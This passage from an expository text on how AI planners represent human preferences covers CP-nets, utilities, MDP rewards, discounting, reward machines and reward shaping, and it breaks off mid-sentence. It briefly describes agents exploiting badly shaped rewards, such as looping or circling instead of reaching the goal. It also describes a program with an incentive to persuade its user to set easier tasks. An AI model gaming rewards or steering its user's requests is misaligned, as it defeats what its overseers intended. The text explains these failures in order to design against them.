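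Searching for the sequence is itself a planning problem. Each improvement works like a STRIPS action whose preconditions are the values of the parents, and the search can reach dead ends. Suppose someone prefers a black jacket to a white one and black trousers to white ones, and wants a red shirt if the jacket and trousers match and a white shirt if they don't. A black jacket with white trousers and a white shirt is better for him than a white jacket with white trousers and a red shirt, because improving the jacket and then the shirt turns the second outfit into the first. But a program that begins by improving the trousers to black can never change them back to white, so it has to start again.

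How hard the problem is depends on the shape of the network. For yes-or-no attributes with a fixed limit on the number of parents, Boutilier and colleagues report these results:

| Shape of the network | Difficulty of comparing two outcomes |
|---|---|
| A tree, in which each attribute has at most one parent | time grows with the square of the number of attributes |
| No loops, even if we ignore the direction of the arrows | polynomial time |
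| At most one directed path between any two attributes | NP-complete |
| Any acyclic network | at least as hard as the row above; they left open whether the problem is in NP |

The NP-complete case, like exact calculation in belief networks, probably has no method that is always fast. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008), in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets*, proved that the comparison is PSPACE-complete for CP-nets that may contain cycles. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, a class that includes every problem in NP. Checking whether any ranking fits the person's statements is also PSPACE-complete. Because the result covers CP-nets in general, it does not by itself show that acyclic ones are equally hard.

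Often a program only needs to answer an easier question. To show a nurse a list of possible deliveries, it needs only an order that doesn't contradict her stated preferences. To order two outcomes, the program checks each attribute on which they differ but agree on everything above it in the network. If one outcome has the better value on all of these attributes, the program can safely rank it higher. If each outcome is better on some of them, either order is consistent. In an acyclic network, this takes little time even for a long list. However, parts of the resulting order are arbitrary, and the program should not present them to the nurse as her own preferences.

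### Uncertain results and UCP-nets

Suppose the diner can either have fish with red wine for certain or toss a coin between her best meal, fish with white, and her worst, meat with white. The CP-net cannot settle this choice because it ranks fish with red between the other two meals but doesn't record how far it is from either. The courier has the same problem, since its two wards rank the outcomes alike but need different routes.

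A planner could use a rule that needs no numbers, and Boutilier expresses two such rules in a logic of preference and likelihood. Maximin picks the action whose worst possible result is best, so the diner gets fish with red. Maximax picks the action whose best possible result is best, so she gets the coin toss. Neither rule would suit both wards, because maximin always sends the robot the long way and maximax always sends it the short way. The logic ranks situations by preference and by likelihood, but it has no common scale for trading one against the other.

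Boutilier, Bacchus and Brafman (2001), in *UCP-Networks*, add that scale by putting a utility in each row of the CP-net's tables. The utility of an outcome is the sum of one entry from each table. Here are two diners, Ana and Ben, who have the same CP-net:

| Entry or meal | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Fish | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |
| White, given fish | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Red, given fish | 0.1 | 0.1 |
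| Red, given meat | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| White, given meat | 0 | 0 |
| **Total for fish-white** | 1 | 1 |
| **Total for fish-red** | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| **Total for meat-red** | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Total for meat-white** | 0 | 0 |

The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for both of them. Ana should order fish with red, which is worth 0.7 to her, and Ben should let the waiter toss the coin.

The entries must agree with the rankings in the CP-net. Moving from meat to fish must raise the total whichever wine is served. With red wine, Ben gains 0.3 from the fish and loses 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 because red suits fish less well than meat, so he still gains overall. If red with meat were worth 0.5 to him, he would lose 0.4 and prefer the meat. In general, the gain from improving a parent must be at least as large as the loss it can cause in its children's tables. The designer can test this for each attribute separately.

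A UCP-net is a generalised additive utility function that also meets this condition. The planner compares two outcomes by adding up their entries, and the condition lets it find the best outcome quickly by going down the list of attributes. It can sometimes compare risky plans without looking at every table. Suppose one plan gives Ana fish with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. The first table alone puts the first plan ahead by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Her wine entries run only from 0 to 0.4, so they cannot reverse that lead.

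The same condition rules out some utility functions. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an outcome is worth 9 if both of two yes-or-no attributes hold, 8 if neither does, and 1 or 2 if only one does. The preference for each attribute depends on the other, so neither can be the parent. Combining the attributes into one works here too, but a large combined table loses the advantage of a network.

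### Not yet known, indifferent, or impossible to compare

A planner may have no ranking of two outcomes for three different reasons, and the designer should respond differently to each:

| Situation | What it means | What the planner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | The person may have a preference, but nobody has recorded it. | Ask, if the answer could change the plan. |
| Indifferent | The person finds the outcomes equally good. | Choose either, or let cost decide. |
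| Cannot be compared | The person has considered both and finds neither better, nor are they equal. | Show her the choice, or follow an agreed rule. |

A program can keep every utility function that fits the answers so far. Pigozzi and colleagues describe a method in which one option is necessarily preferred to another if it is at least as good under all of those functions, and possibly preferred if it is at least as good under even one of them. If the staff have said only that L is between 0.5 and 0.8, the short route is necessarily preferred at 0.85. If L could be anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9, each route is possibly preferred and another question is worthwhile. Further answers can only add necessary preferences and remove possible ones.

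A small improvement can distinguish indifference from incomparability. If a nurse finds two deliveries equally good, making one a minute faster should make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, she found them incomparable, not equally good. A CP-net can also record the difference. During its search, the program may change one value of an attribute into another in either direction if the two are equally good, but in neither direction if they are incomparable.

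Indifference is easy to record incorrectly in a CP-net. Suppose a diner says, "I don't mind whether I have fish or meat, but I want white with fish and red with meat." If the designer enters fish and meat as equally good, everything else equal, then fish-white must be as good as meat-white, and fish-red as good as meat-red. But the diner prefers fish-white to fish-red and meat-red to meat-white, so no ranking fits all four comparisons. She probably meant that fish-white and meat-red are equally good, which the designer can record by treating the meal as one attribute.

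Unstated preferences can also be mistaken for indifference. Boutilier suggests assuming that people have only the preferences they state, so that they don't have to list everything they don't care about. Under this assumption, a nurse who never mentioned vibration is treated as indifferent to it, but may simply not have thought of it.

### Are human preferences too incomplete for a utility function?

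A single utility function cannot represent incomparable outcomes, because the completeness axiom rules them out. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that this misrepresents people, whose values may have no common scale. Their example is someone who can stay in a democracy, where she faces a severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. The options are good and bad in such different ways that she may reasonably judge neither better, and a little more money in the second country need not make moving the better option. They cite experiments that found incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations.

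They also object that a preference leaves out the reasons for it. If a program's only record is that a nurse chose the slow route yesterday, it can't predict what she would want on a new route. If the record also shows that she was protecting a fragile sample, the program has some basis for a prediction. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. People evaluate the options by each of their values, combine those evaluations where they can, and then act on a ranking that may still have gaps. To represent the gaps, they suggest CP-nets, utilities with several dimensions, or utilities that are ranges instead of single numbers.

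Defenders of expected utility reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave them open to exploitation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues credit the most extensive version of this argument to the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose a nurse cannot rank a prompt, warm sample against a late, cool one. She still could not rank them if the prompt sample were slightly warmer, though she would prefer it not to be. She starts with the original prompt sample and swaps it for the late one, since she doesn't think it worse. She then swaps the late one for the warmer prompt sample, for the same reason. Her preferences allowed both swaps, but she now has a worse version of the sample she started with. Someone with complete and transitive preferences would have refused one of the swaps.

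The philosophers Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen answer that the nurse can refuse any offer that is worse than something she has already turned down. She gave up the original prompt sample, so she refuses the warmer one. This policy violates a principle that Gustafsson's argument relies on, that a rational choice depends only on the options still ahead, because the nurse also considers what she used to have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the principle should be dropped. Whoever is right about rationality, the policy prevents the loss, so the argument shows that a planner with incomplete preferences has to remember what it gave up, but not that it must be exploitable.

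Defenders can also cite Poole and Mackworth's point that an agent has to act. If the designer leaves the choice between two routes open, the program may choose by an accident of its code, such as which route comes first in a list. With a utility, the staff can at least see the decision and dispute it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They value utility functions for being compact, and grant that people are usually willing to combine their values into one within a particular context. Sending blood samples from a hospital ward is such a context, so "I don't know" answers about L probably come from a lack of thought more often than from a clash of values. The objection matters more for a general assistant that gives career advice, because a complete ranking could lead it to push someone towards an option she has not judged better.

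Gaps in preferences might even be useful in such an assistant. A program that tries to maximize its total success over all the tasks it will ever receive has an incentive to persuade its user to set easier ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, building on work by Thornley, suggest giving the program complete preferences within each sequence of tasks but none between different sequences. It would then try to do each task well without trying to change which tasks it gets. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

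### Leaving preferences in plain sentences

With a language model, a designer can store what people say instead of tables, including their reasons, conditions and exceptions. Boutilier gives the example of a firm that wants to deliver parts within 24 hours unless the customer's account is overdue, but still wants to meet that deadline if an overdue customer is important enough. His logic needs a formal statement for each condition, whereas a manager can type the whole policy into a prompt.

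The model then has to remember the sentences and apply them at the right moment. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) introduced a benchmark, PrefEval, to test this. In its conversations, users state or imply a preference, and the model later has to follow it without a reminder. The researchers tested ten leading models of the time on 20 topics, in conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The models had to write an answer in some tasks and classify one in others. With default settings, accuracy fell below 10% once a conversation was longer than ten turns. Implied preferences were harder for the models to follow than stated ones.

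Reminding the model of the preference reduced the drop but did not remove it. This suggests that many of the failures came from not using the sentence, since a model that could not understand it would gain little from seeing it again. The models are now old, so the 10% is a poor guide to what current ones can do. It is still a sensible precaution to keep the preferences in a separate file and give them to the model each time it makes a decision, since this takes little effort and the model then doesn't have to find them in a long conversation.

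A model can store every sentence it is given and still lack the information it needs. Suppose both wards tell the courier, "We'd like samples on time, but don't take silly risks." Like "late is bad", the sentence fits both wards, although they want different routes. A model that reads it has to decide what counts as a silly risk, in effect choosing its own L. The staff cannot look that number up, but they can estimate it by asking the model which route it would take at several levels of risk. If the answers are wrong, they can add their own L to the file. A separate planner can then use the number directly, and the model need only explain the result.

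Conversation can also change the preferences a designer hopes to record. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences as they interact with a system, and that testing whether the system satisfies those preferences cannot show whether it respected people or shaped what they want. If a system asks a nurse, "You'd rather be safe than fast, wouldn't you?", the wording may have influenced her "yes". A designer who stores the question and the date with each answer can later see what prompted it and ask her again in neutral words.

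## Turning preferences into rewards for step-by-step planning

So far, the courier has chosen a route once and then seen the outcome. A robot that works all day makes many choices, and each one changes what it can do next. Nobody can give every possible history its own utility, because with just two options at each step, there are over a million possible sequences of choices after twenty steps. A Markov decision process (MDP) instead assigns a number, called the reward, to each step and adds up the rewards.

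### How an MDP assigns values

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe the model in detail. Its main parts are:

- States, which describe the situation at one moment, including everything about the past that helps to predict the future.
- Actions, which the agent can choose.
- Transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.
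- Rewards R(s, a), which may be negative.
- A horizon (the number of steps to plan for) or a discount factor γ, which reduces the weight of later rewards.

The transition probabilities express beliefs and the rewards express preferences. A policy specifies an action for each state. The value of a state is the expected total reward from there on under the best policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

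V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)]

The value of a state is therefore the best available sum of an immediate reward and the average value of the next state.

Suppose the danger in the courier's short corridor comes from a patch of floor in the second half. It is wet half the time, and then the robot falls with probability 0.3, so the overall risk is still 0.15. From halfway, the robot can see the patch and can turn back, which makes the sample late. A prompt delivery earns 1, a late one earns L, and nothing else earns anything. With γ = 1 and L = 0.9, the planner works backwards from the halfway point:

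| State | Short corridor | Long route | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway, floor dry | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Halfway, floor wet | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| At the ward | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

This ward's robot, which used to take the long route, should now start down the short corridor and turn back if the floor is wet. The ward with L = 0.6 gains nothing from the chance to turn back, because its robot should keep going even if the floor is wet.

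The best action can also depend on how many steps remain. In an example from Boutilier and colleagues, an office robot earns 3 for each step at which nobody is waiting for coffee and 1 for each step at which no mail is waiting. Handing over mail always works, but handing over coffee works only 30% of the time. If the robot is holding both and has one action left, it should deliver the mail, which has an expected reward of 1, compared with 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for the coffee. If it is holding neither and has three actions left, it should fetch coffee, because it will have two chances to deliver it. The expected reward is 2.43 for fetching coffee and 2 for fetching mail.

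### From utilities over histories to rewards

Adding up rewards assumes that each step's contribution doesn't depend on what happens at the other steps. This is the additive form of multi-attribute utility, with steps in place of attributes, and it can fail in the same way.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, point out that any utility function over histories can be turned into rewards if the rewards may depend on the whole past. The reward for a step is simply the change in utility that it causes:

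r(step, history so far) = u(history with the step) − u(history so far)

These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history minus that of the empty one. But calculating them may require a full record of what has happened so far. Suppose the staff subtract 10 from the utility if a sample has ever been warm. The first warm minute then lowers the reward by 10 and later ones don't lower it, so the planner has to know whether the sample was warm before. If the designer instead subtracts 10 for every warm minute, a sample that is warm for five minutes loses 50 instead of the 10 the staff intended.

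A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. MDPs normally use Markov rewards because the planner then doesn't need to track how the robot reached its current state.

Poole (1996), in *A Framework for Decision-Theoretic Planning I*, assigns utility only to the state in which a plan ends. His robot gets 1,000 for reaching a laboratory and −1,000 for crashing, plus whatever remains of the 200 units of resources it started with. Since the resources are part of the state, the final state reflects how much of them the route used. This method works for a single delivery, but it cannot evaluate a job that never ends unless the designer invents a stopping point.

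Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the robot's decisions, even though adding a constant to every utility cannot. Suppose the reward is -1 for each minute and 10 for a delivery. A three-minute trip then scores 7 and an eight-minute trip scores 2. If the designer adds 2 to every minute's reward to avoid negative numbers, the scores become 13 and 18, and the robot takes the longer trip. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change any decisions.

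### Why discount later rewards?

A robot that makes deliveries indefinitely can collect an unlimited total under many different policies, so the total may not show which policy is best. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ below 1:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A reward of 1 at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ = 0.90 and 20 if γ = 0.95.

The choice of γ can change what the robot does. Suppose it can do a small job now for a reward of 6 or a larger one that pays 10 after five steps:

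| Discount factor | Larger job | Small job | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 × 0.90⁵ = 5.90 | 6 | small job |
| 0.95 | 10 × 0.95⁵ = 7.74 | 6 | larger job |

In *Non-Traditional Objective Functions for MDPs*, Koenig, Muise and Sanner note that people often discount future rewards purely for mathematical convenience. That convenience doesn't give a hospital a reason to prefer the small job. Boutilier and colleagues advise checking that discounting is appropriate, and describe two justifications for it.

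One reason to discount later rewards is that people may want them sooner, for example because they can invest them. This impatience is a preference. The other reason is that the process may end before the reward arrives, which is a belief. If the robot has a 5% chance of breaking down for good at each step, it survives five steps with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the larger job is worth 7.74 on average even to a perfectly patient ward. If an engineer fits a better motor and the risk falls to 1%, γ should rise to 0.99. The new motor would be no reason to change γ if 0.95 expressed impatience.

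A designer who discounts for both impatience and the risk of breakdown should store two factors and multiply them. If each factor is 0.95, γ is 0.9025 and the larger job is worth 5.99, just less than the small one. If the transition probabilities already include the 5% breakdown risk and the designer also sets γ to 0.95 to account for it, the risk is counted twice, and the robot will wrongly choose the small job for a ward that doesn't mind waiting.

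The appropriate discount factor γ also depends on the length of a step. If the steps shrink from a minute to ten seconds and γ stays at 0.95, a reward of 10 after five minutes is worth only 10 × 0.95³⁰ = 2.15.

Designers don't have to use a single discount factor γ. Bowling and colleagues let γ vary with what happens at each step, and credit Silviu Pitis with showing that no fixed factor can capture every preference we might consider rational. For tasks with no set end, designers can also use the average reward per step, which needs no discounting.

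### Tasks that no Markov reward can express

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error to collect reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that all goals can be well described as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests this for three ways of defining a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of histories. It shows that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

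Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the agent has to choose a different action in each state. Suppose the courier robot makes a morning trip and an afternoon trip, each along corridor A or corridor B. To share out the noise, the staff want it to use each corridor once. Either order is acceptable, but using the same corridor twice is not.

Let a and b be the afternoon rewards for corridors A and B. If the robot used A in the morning, B must be better in the afternoon, so b > a. If it used B in the morning, A must be better, so a > b, which contradicts the first case. The morning rewards don't resolve the contradiction, because they are the same whichever corridor the robot takes later. Discounting doesn't either, because it scales a and b by the same factor.

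The designer could reward only one acceptable plan, giving a reward of 1 for taking corridor A in the morning and 1 for taking corridor B in the afternoon. The robot then behaves well until somebody closes corridor A one morning. It has to take B, and it takes B again in the afternoon because the reward for that is still 1.

Abel and colleagues also generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, there were some sets that no reward function could express, and rewards could express fewer sets when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble the ones people want, so these results do not show how often a designer will meet the problem. More usefully, the paper gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function if one exists and otherwise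 reports that none exists.

The algorithm needs an accurate model of the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that each of several environments may have a reward function that expresses a given task, even though no single function works in all of them. A reward checked on one hospital's floor plan may therefore fail on another's.

### When rewards are enough

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what preferences must be like for Markov rewards to represent them. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, and require the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Then they add a fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires that for any first step t and any two continuations A and B,

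u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the first step. That step may weaken the preference between the continuations or remove it, but cannot reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some Markov reward, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, represents them.

The staff's preferences about the two corridor trips break the fifth axiom. They prefer B after a morning in A, and A after a morning in B. However they rank the afternoon trips alone, at least one of the mornings changes that ranking in a way that no γ(t) allows.

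The theorem establishes which preferences rewards can express, but not whether people's preferences are of that kind. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that using a reward function rules out goals that cannot be compared or have no common measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raise the same objection to utility functions, and using rewards instead does not answer it.

Limits on risk cause a different problem. Suppose a hospital allows at most a 10% chance of losing a sample and, within that limit, wants as many prompt deliveries as possible. The short route has a 15% risk, so the robot must take the long one. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody will cancel the trip before the robot leaves. The overall chance of losing the sample by the short route drops to 7.5%, so the robot should now plan to take it. But a cancellation has nothing to do with which route is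 better if the trip goes ahead, so the hospital's preferences violate independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar abstract example and show that such limits can violate continuity too. A hospital may still have legal reasons for a limit, but it should apply the limit to trips that take place.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives more specific tests for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve attitudes to risk, and "modal" tasks, which concern what could happen as well as what does happen. These tests are probably easier for a designer to use than the axioms because they apply directly to a proposed objective.

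### Adding memory to the state

The corridor problem is solved if the state records which corridor the robot used in the morning. The afternoon reward can then be 1 for using the other corridor and 0 for using the same one. Boutilier and colleagues point out that whether a preference can be split into step rewards depends on how the designer describes the states. For instance, to express "do not let mail sit for more than ten minutes", the state needs to include how long the mail has been sitting.

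A reward machine keeps this memory separate from the description of the building. It has a small set of memory states, and events such as "the robot used corridor A" move it from one to another and determine the reward. This one handles the two trips:

| Memory | Event | New memory | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trip yet | uses A | used A | 0 |
| No trip yet | uses B | used B | 0 |
| Used A | uses B | finished | 1 |
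| Used A | uses A | finished | 0 |
| Used B | uses A | finished | 1 |
| Used B | uses B | finished | 0 |

If corridor A is closed in the morning, the robot uses B, the memory becomes "used B", and the robot takes A in the afternoon. The planner works with pairs of a building state and a memory state, so a building model with 1,000 states and four memory states needs at most 4,000 pairs. These pairs are the states of an ordinary MDP with a Markov reward.

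Many planners treat more complicated instructions similarly. Koenig and colleagues give the examples of always returning to a charging station eventually and serving every customer within five time units of a request. Designers can write these in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states. The most popular method then translates the formula into an automaton, the same general kind of machine as the table above, and adds it to the planning problem.

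Memory does not fix every failure. However much the robot remembers, the hospital's 10% limit still violates independence, and the robot still does not know how to rank two outcomes that the staff find incomparable.

### Risk and deadlines

A planner that maximises expected total reward is neutral about risk in whatever the rewards measure. If the rewards count minutes, a certain delay of 10 minutes is as bad as an even chance of 0 or 20. Staff who dislike very long delays need a utility function U that applies to the total:

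maximise E[U(r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …)]

Applying U to each step separately does not work. Suppose a delivery must take no more than 20 minutes, so U is 1 for a time within the limit and 0 otherwise. Two 12-minute stages each get a 1, but the whole trip takes 24 minutes and gets a 0.

The best action may now depend on the running total. Suppose the second stage has a steady route that takes 10 minutes and a risky one that is equally likely to take 6 or 18. If the robot has used 8 minutes, it should take the steady route and arrive after 18. If it has used 12, the steady route will miss the deadline, so the robot should take the risky one even though it is slower on average. The planner therefore has to include elapsed time in the state.

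According to Koenig and colleagues, exponential functions are the only non-linear utilities that avoid this extra memory. These functions imply that a person's attitude to risk does not depend on how much she has already gained, but people usually become less cautious as they get richer. Exponential functions also cannot represent a strict deadline. For other functions, planners can store a curve for each state that gives the state's value at every running total, and approximate the curve with straight lines to save memory.

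Pimentel and Brem (1994), in *Robust Planning in Uncertain Environments*, show what a setting for caution can do. Their robot stacks blocks and scores more for placing valuable blocks higher. The planner rescales the score V to run from 0 to 1 and maximises the expected value of V^(1−R), where a higher R makes it more cautious. They made one plan with R = 0.5 and another with R = 0.6, and ran 10,000 simulations in which actions that could fail succeeded 72% of the time:

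| | R = 0.5 | R = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 32.06 | 31.50 |
| Standard deviation | 9.67 | 6.82 |
| Score if every action succeeds | 51 | 43 |

The cautious plan reduced the average score by less than 2% and the spread of scores by almost 30%. Because the 72% is a belief about the robot arm and R is a preference about risk, the designer can change one without changing the other.

Subtracting a penalty for variance is a less sensible way to express caution. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the agent does better by choosing the opposite of what it received. Its total is then always 1, but it turns down a reward of 1 whenever it has already received 1.

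A curve like U is meant for rewards in physical units, such as minutes or battery charge. A designer should not apply one to numbers that already include an attitude to risk. The courier's L, for example, came from a choice between gambles, so expected utility already treats risk as the staff want.

### Hints that change the task

A learning robot that earns a reward only on delivery may wander for a long time before it finds the laboratory. To speed up learning, designers often add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. These added rewards can change which policy is best.

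Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example without discounting. Each move between places has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. The designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, so a move forward now has a reward of 2, while a move back still has a reward of −1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and the agent gets more total reward by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

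Randløv and Alstrøm reported a similar result in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). They rewarded a program for steering a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for steering away. The program learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved which hints are safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds this hint to the reward for moving from s to s′:

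F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These hints leave the best policies unchanged. Without knowing more about the MDP, the designer can't be sure that any other kind of hint will do the same. The proof shows that the hints lower the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the order of the actions stays the same.

In Klassen's example, potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four places before the goal make the hints safe. The hint for a move forward still adds 3, but the hint for a move back now subtracts 3. These cancel, so going forward and back reduces the total reward by 2, as it did before the designer added any hints.

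Discounting can hide an unsafe hint. With γ = 0.95, going back and forth forever in Klassen's example is worth only about 11, while going straight to the goal is worth about 91. The faulty hint would pass a test at that setting but fail if somebody raised γ to 1. Hints can also reward a robot for failing near its goal. Without discounting, the hints on a trip add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, so a robot that falls beside the laboratory gains from the hints if it keeps a high potential for being close. Giving every ending a potential of 0 prevents this.

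A good potential is an estimate of the state's true value. In an experiment Klassen describes, a robot crosses a grid and each move succeeds 80% of the time, so the potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This puts a belief about the robot's movements into its rewards, which would normally be a mistake. Here a wrong estimate may slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

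*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that robotics has mostly relied on ordinary reward shaping, and that most studies of potential-based shaping used grid worlds and other small problems. The theorem guarantees only that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies, not that a robot will find a good policy in the training time available.

The theorem is also useful when a language model writes the reward code. A designer can take the task reward from the staff, ask the model only for a potential function, and use fixed code to calculate the hints from it. If every ending has a potential of 0, a poor suggestion from the model can waste training time but cannot make circling the corridor better than delivering the sample.

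## What goes wrong when a desire is stored as a belief

A program that stores a desire among its beliefs may treat something as true or likely because somebody wants it, which is wishful thinking. In MYCIN's mixed rules, the preference was hidden in a recommendation, but here it distorts the program's picture of the world, on which every plan is based. A shaping potential does the reverse by putting a belief among a planner's rewards, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a wrong potential leaves the best policy unchanged. No such guarantee covers a desire stored as a belief.

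### Desires as default conclusions

Much of what a robot knows about a hospital is normally true but has exceptions. Default logic represents this knowledge with rules of the form "if A, conclude C, unless something contradicts C". When two of these rules conflict, the logic allows more than one set of conclusions, each called an extension.

*Desires and Defaults* (Thomason, 2000) uses default rules for desires as well as beliefs. Most planning programs take their goals as given, whereas people form and drop goals while they plan. For example, someone who finds that her holiday would cost too much might decide to visit fewer places. A rule such as "if coffee is available, have decaf" similarly lets a program work out a goal from its circumstances.

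The trouble starts if the program treats both kinds of rule alike. Thomason imagines a hiker with two beliefs and a desire:

- It is going to rain.
- If it rains, I will get wet.
- Even if it rains, I would not like to get wet.

If all three are ordinary defaults, the last two conflict. One extension contains "I will get wet" and the other contains "I will not get wet". The logic gives no reason to prefer the true one, so the hiker may conclude that she will stay dry and leave her raincoat at home. In another of Thomason's examples, a man's umbrella is at home and he would like to have it in an hour. Without a ban on wishful thinking, he could plan simply to wait.

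The hospital courier can make the same mistake. Suppose a programmer enters "the sample arrives on time" as a default conclusion, alongside the belief that it can arrive on time only if the lift is working. The knowledge base contains no information about the state of the lift. The program concludes that the sample will arrive on time, and therefore that the lift is working, so the planner chooses a route that uses the lift. If the lift is broken, the plan relies on a false belief derived from the staff's wish for a prompt delivery.

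### Letting beliefs override desires

Thomason's first remedy gives beliefs priority over desires. A desire rule applies only if the belief rules that apply at that point don't contradict its conclusion. The hiker's beliefs imply that she will get wet, so they block the wish to stay dry, and only the correct extension remains.

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, built a more general system on this idea. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Intentions here are plans the agent has already adopted. Each of the four components contains conditional rules, and the program draws its conclusions in this order:

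1. Start with the observations, which no rule can override.
2. Apply belief rules until they add nothing new.
3. Apply one rule from the next component, if its conclusion is consistent with everything so far.
4. Return to the belief rules, and continue until no rule in any component applies.

The order of the components determines which one prevails in a conflict. Suppose the staff want a sample delivered at once, but the quickest route crosses the maternity ward, where the hospital bans robots. A courier robot that ranks obligations above desires goes around the ward, while one with the reverse ranking goes through it. Broersen and colleagues call these agents "social" and "selfish", respectively. If the corridor through the ward is closed, the belief that it is closed should stop both robots from using it.

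Six of the 24 possible orders put beliefs first, and Broersen and colleagues call agents with these orders "realistic". Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, describe conflict resolution as what determines an agent's type. Designers can reasonably choose any of the six, since one hospital may want its robots to keep to old plans and another may want them to change plans quickly, but putting desires ahead of beliefs is an error.

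Giving beliefs priority over desires does not solve the lift problem, however. No belief contradicts "the sample arrives on time", so no belief overrides the desire. Thomason gives the same argument about coffee: I would like decaf, I can have it only if it is available, so it must be available.

His second remedy is a test on finished plans. The program uses both beliefs and desires to choose a starting situation and goals, then adds a sequence of actions. It then removes the desire rules and checks whether everything in the plan, including the goal, still follows from the beliefs and the actions. Waiting for the umbrella fails because the man's beliefs don't imply that waiting will bring it to him. The lift plan fails because "the lift is working" followed only from the wish. A route along a corridor that the robot has reason to believe is open would pass.

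Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID*, trace the coffee error to a missing distinction between directions of fit. A belief should change to fit the world, while a desire is a reason to change the world to fit it. In the original BOID, both were rules that ran forwards from a condition to a conclusion. In the revised system, rules for desires run backwards from the desire to its requirements, as in "in order to have decaf, decaf must be available". For the courier, the rule would be "in order to arrive on time, the lift must be working", and the robot would check the lift before adding anything to its beliefs.

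Boutilier's logic avoids the problem by ranking likelihood and preference separately. If a prompt delivery is ideal and requires a working lift, we can infer that *ideally* the lift is working. That conclusion is true, and it is harmless because it does not settle whether the lift works.

A planner should not use desires to settle conflicts between beliefs either. Suppose one nurse reports that the lift is working and another reports that it isn't. The robot could make a better plan if the first nurse were right, but this is no evidence that she is. Thomason gives an example with stacked blocks, in which the plan with the higher utility may rest on a false assumption. If a failed attempt would have no bad consequences, the robot can still try the lift and take another route if the doors stay shut. To judge whether an attempt is safe in this way, it needs to know what happens when an action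 fails, which Thomason thought the planning formalisms of the time had neglected.

### Planning as inference

Wishful thinking can also enter a numerical planner even if nobody writes a wish into its knowledge base. In planning as inference, the program computes which actions it probably took, on the assumption that its plan succeeded. This lets designers reuse existing methods for calculating probabilities.

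Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the usual version. At each step, the model includes an extra yes-or-no variable for whether the step was a success, with

P(success | state, action) = exp(reward)

The reward is therefore the logarithm of the probability of success. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. If every plan has the same number of steps, the designer can ensure this by subtracting the largest reward from every reward.

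The exponential is useful because multiplying the probabilities of success at several steps gives the exponential of their total reward. If each action has only one possible result, the history with the highest total reward becomes the most probable one, and the inference finds the right plan.

The courier's actions have uncertain results. Take the ward with L = 0.9 and multiply its utilities by 4, so that "on time" is worth 4, "late" 3.6 and "lost" 0. Expected utility gives 0.85 × 4 = 3.4 for the short route and 3.6 for the long one, so the robot should take the long route, as before. Planning as inference takes the logarithm of the average exponential instead:

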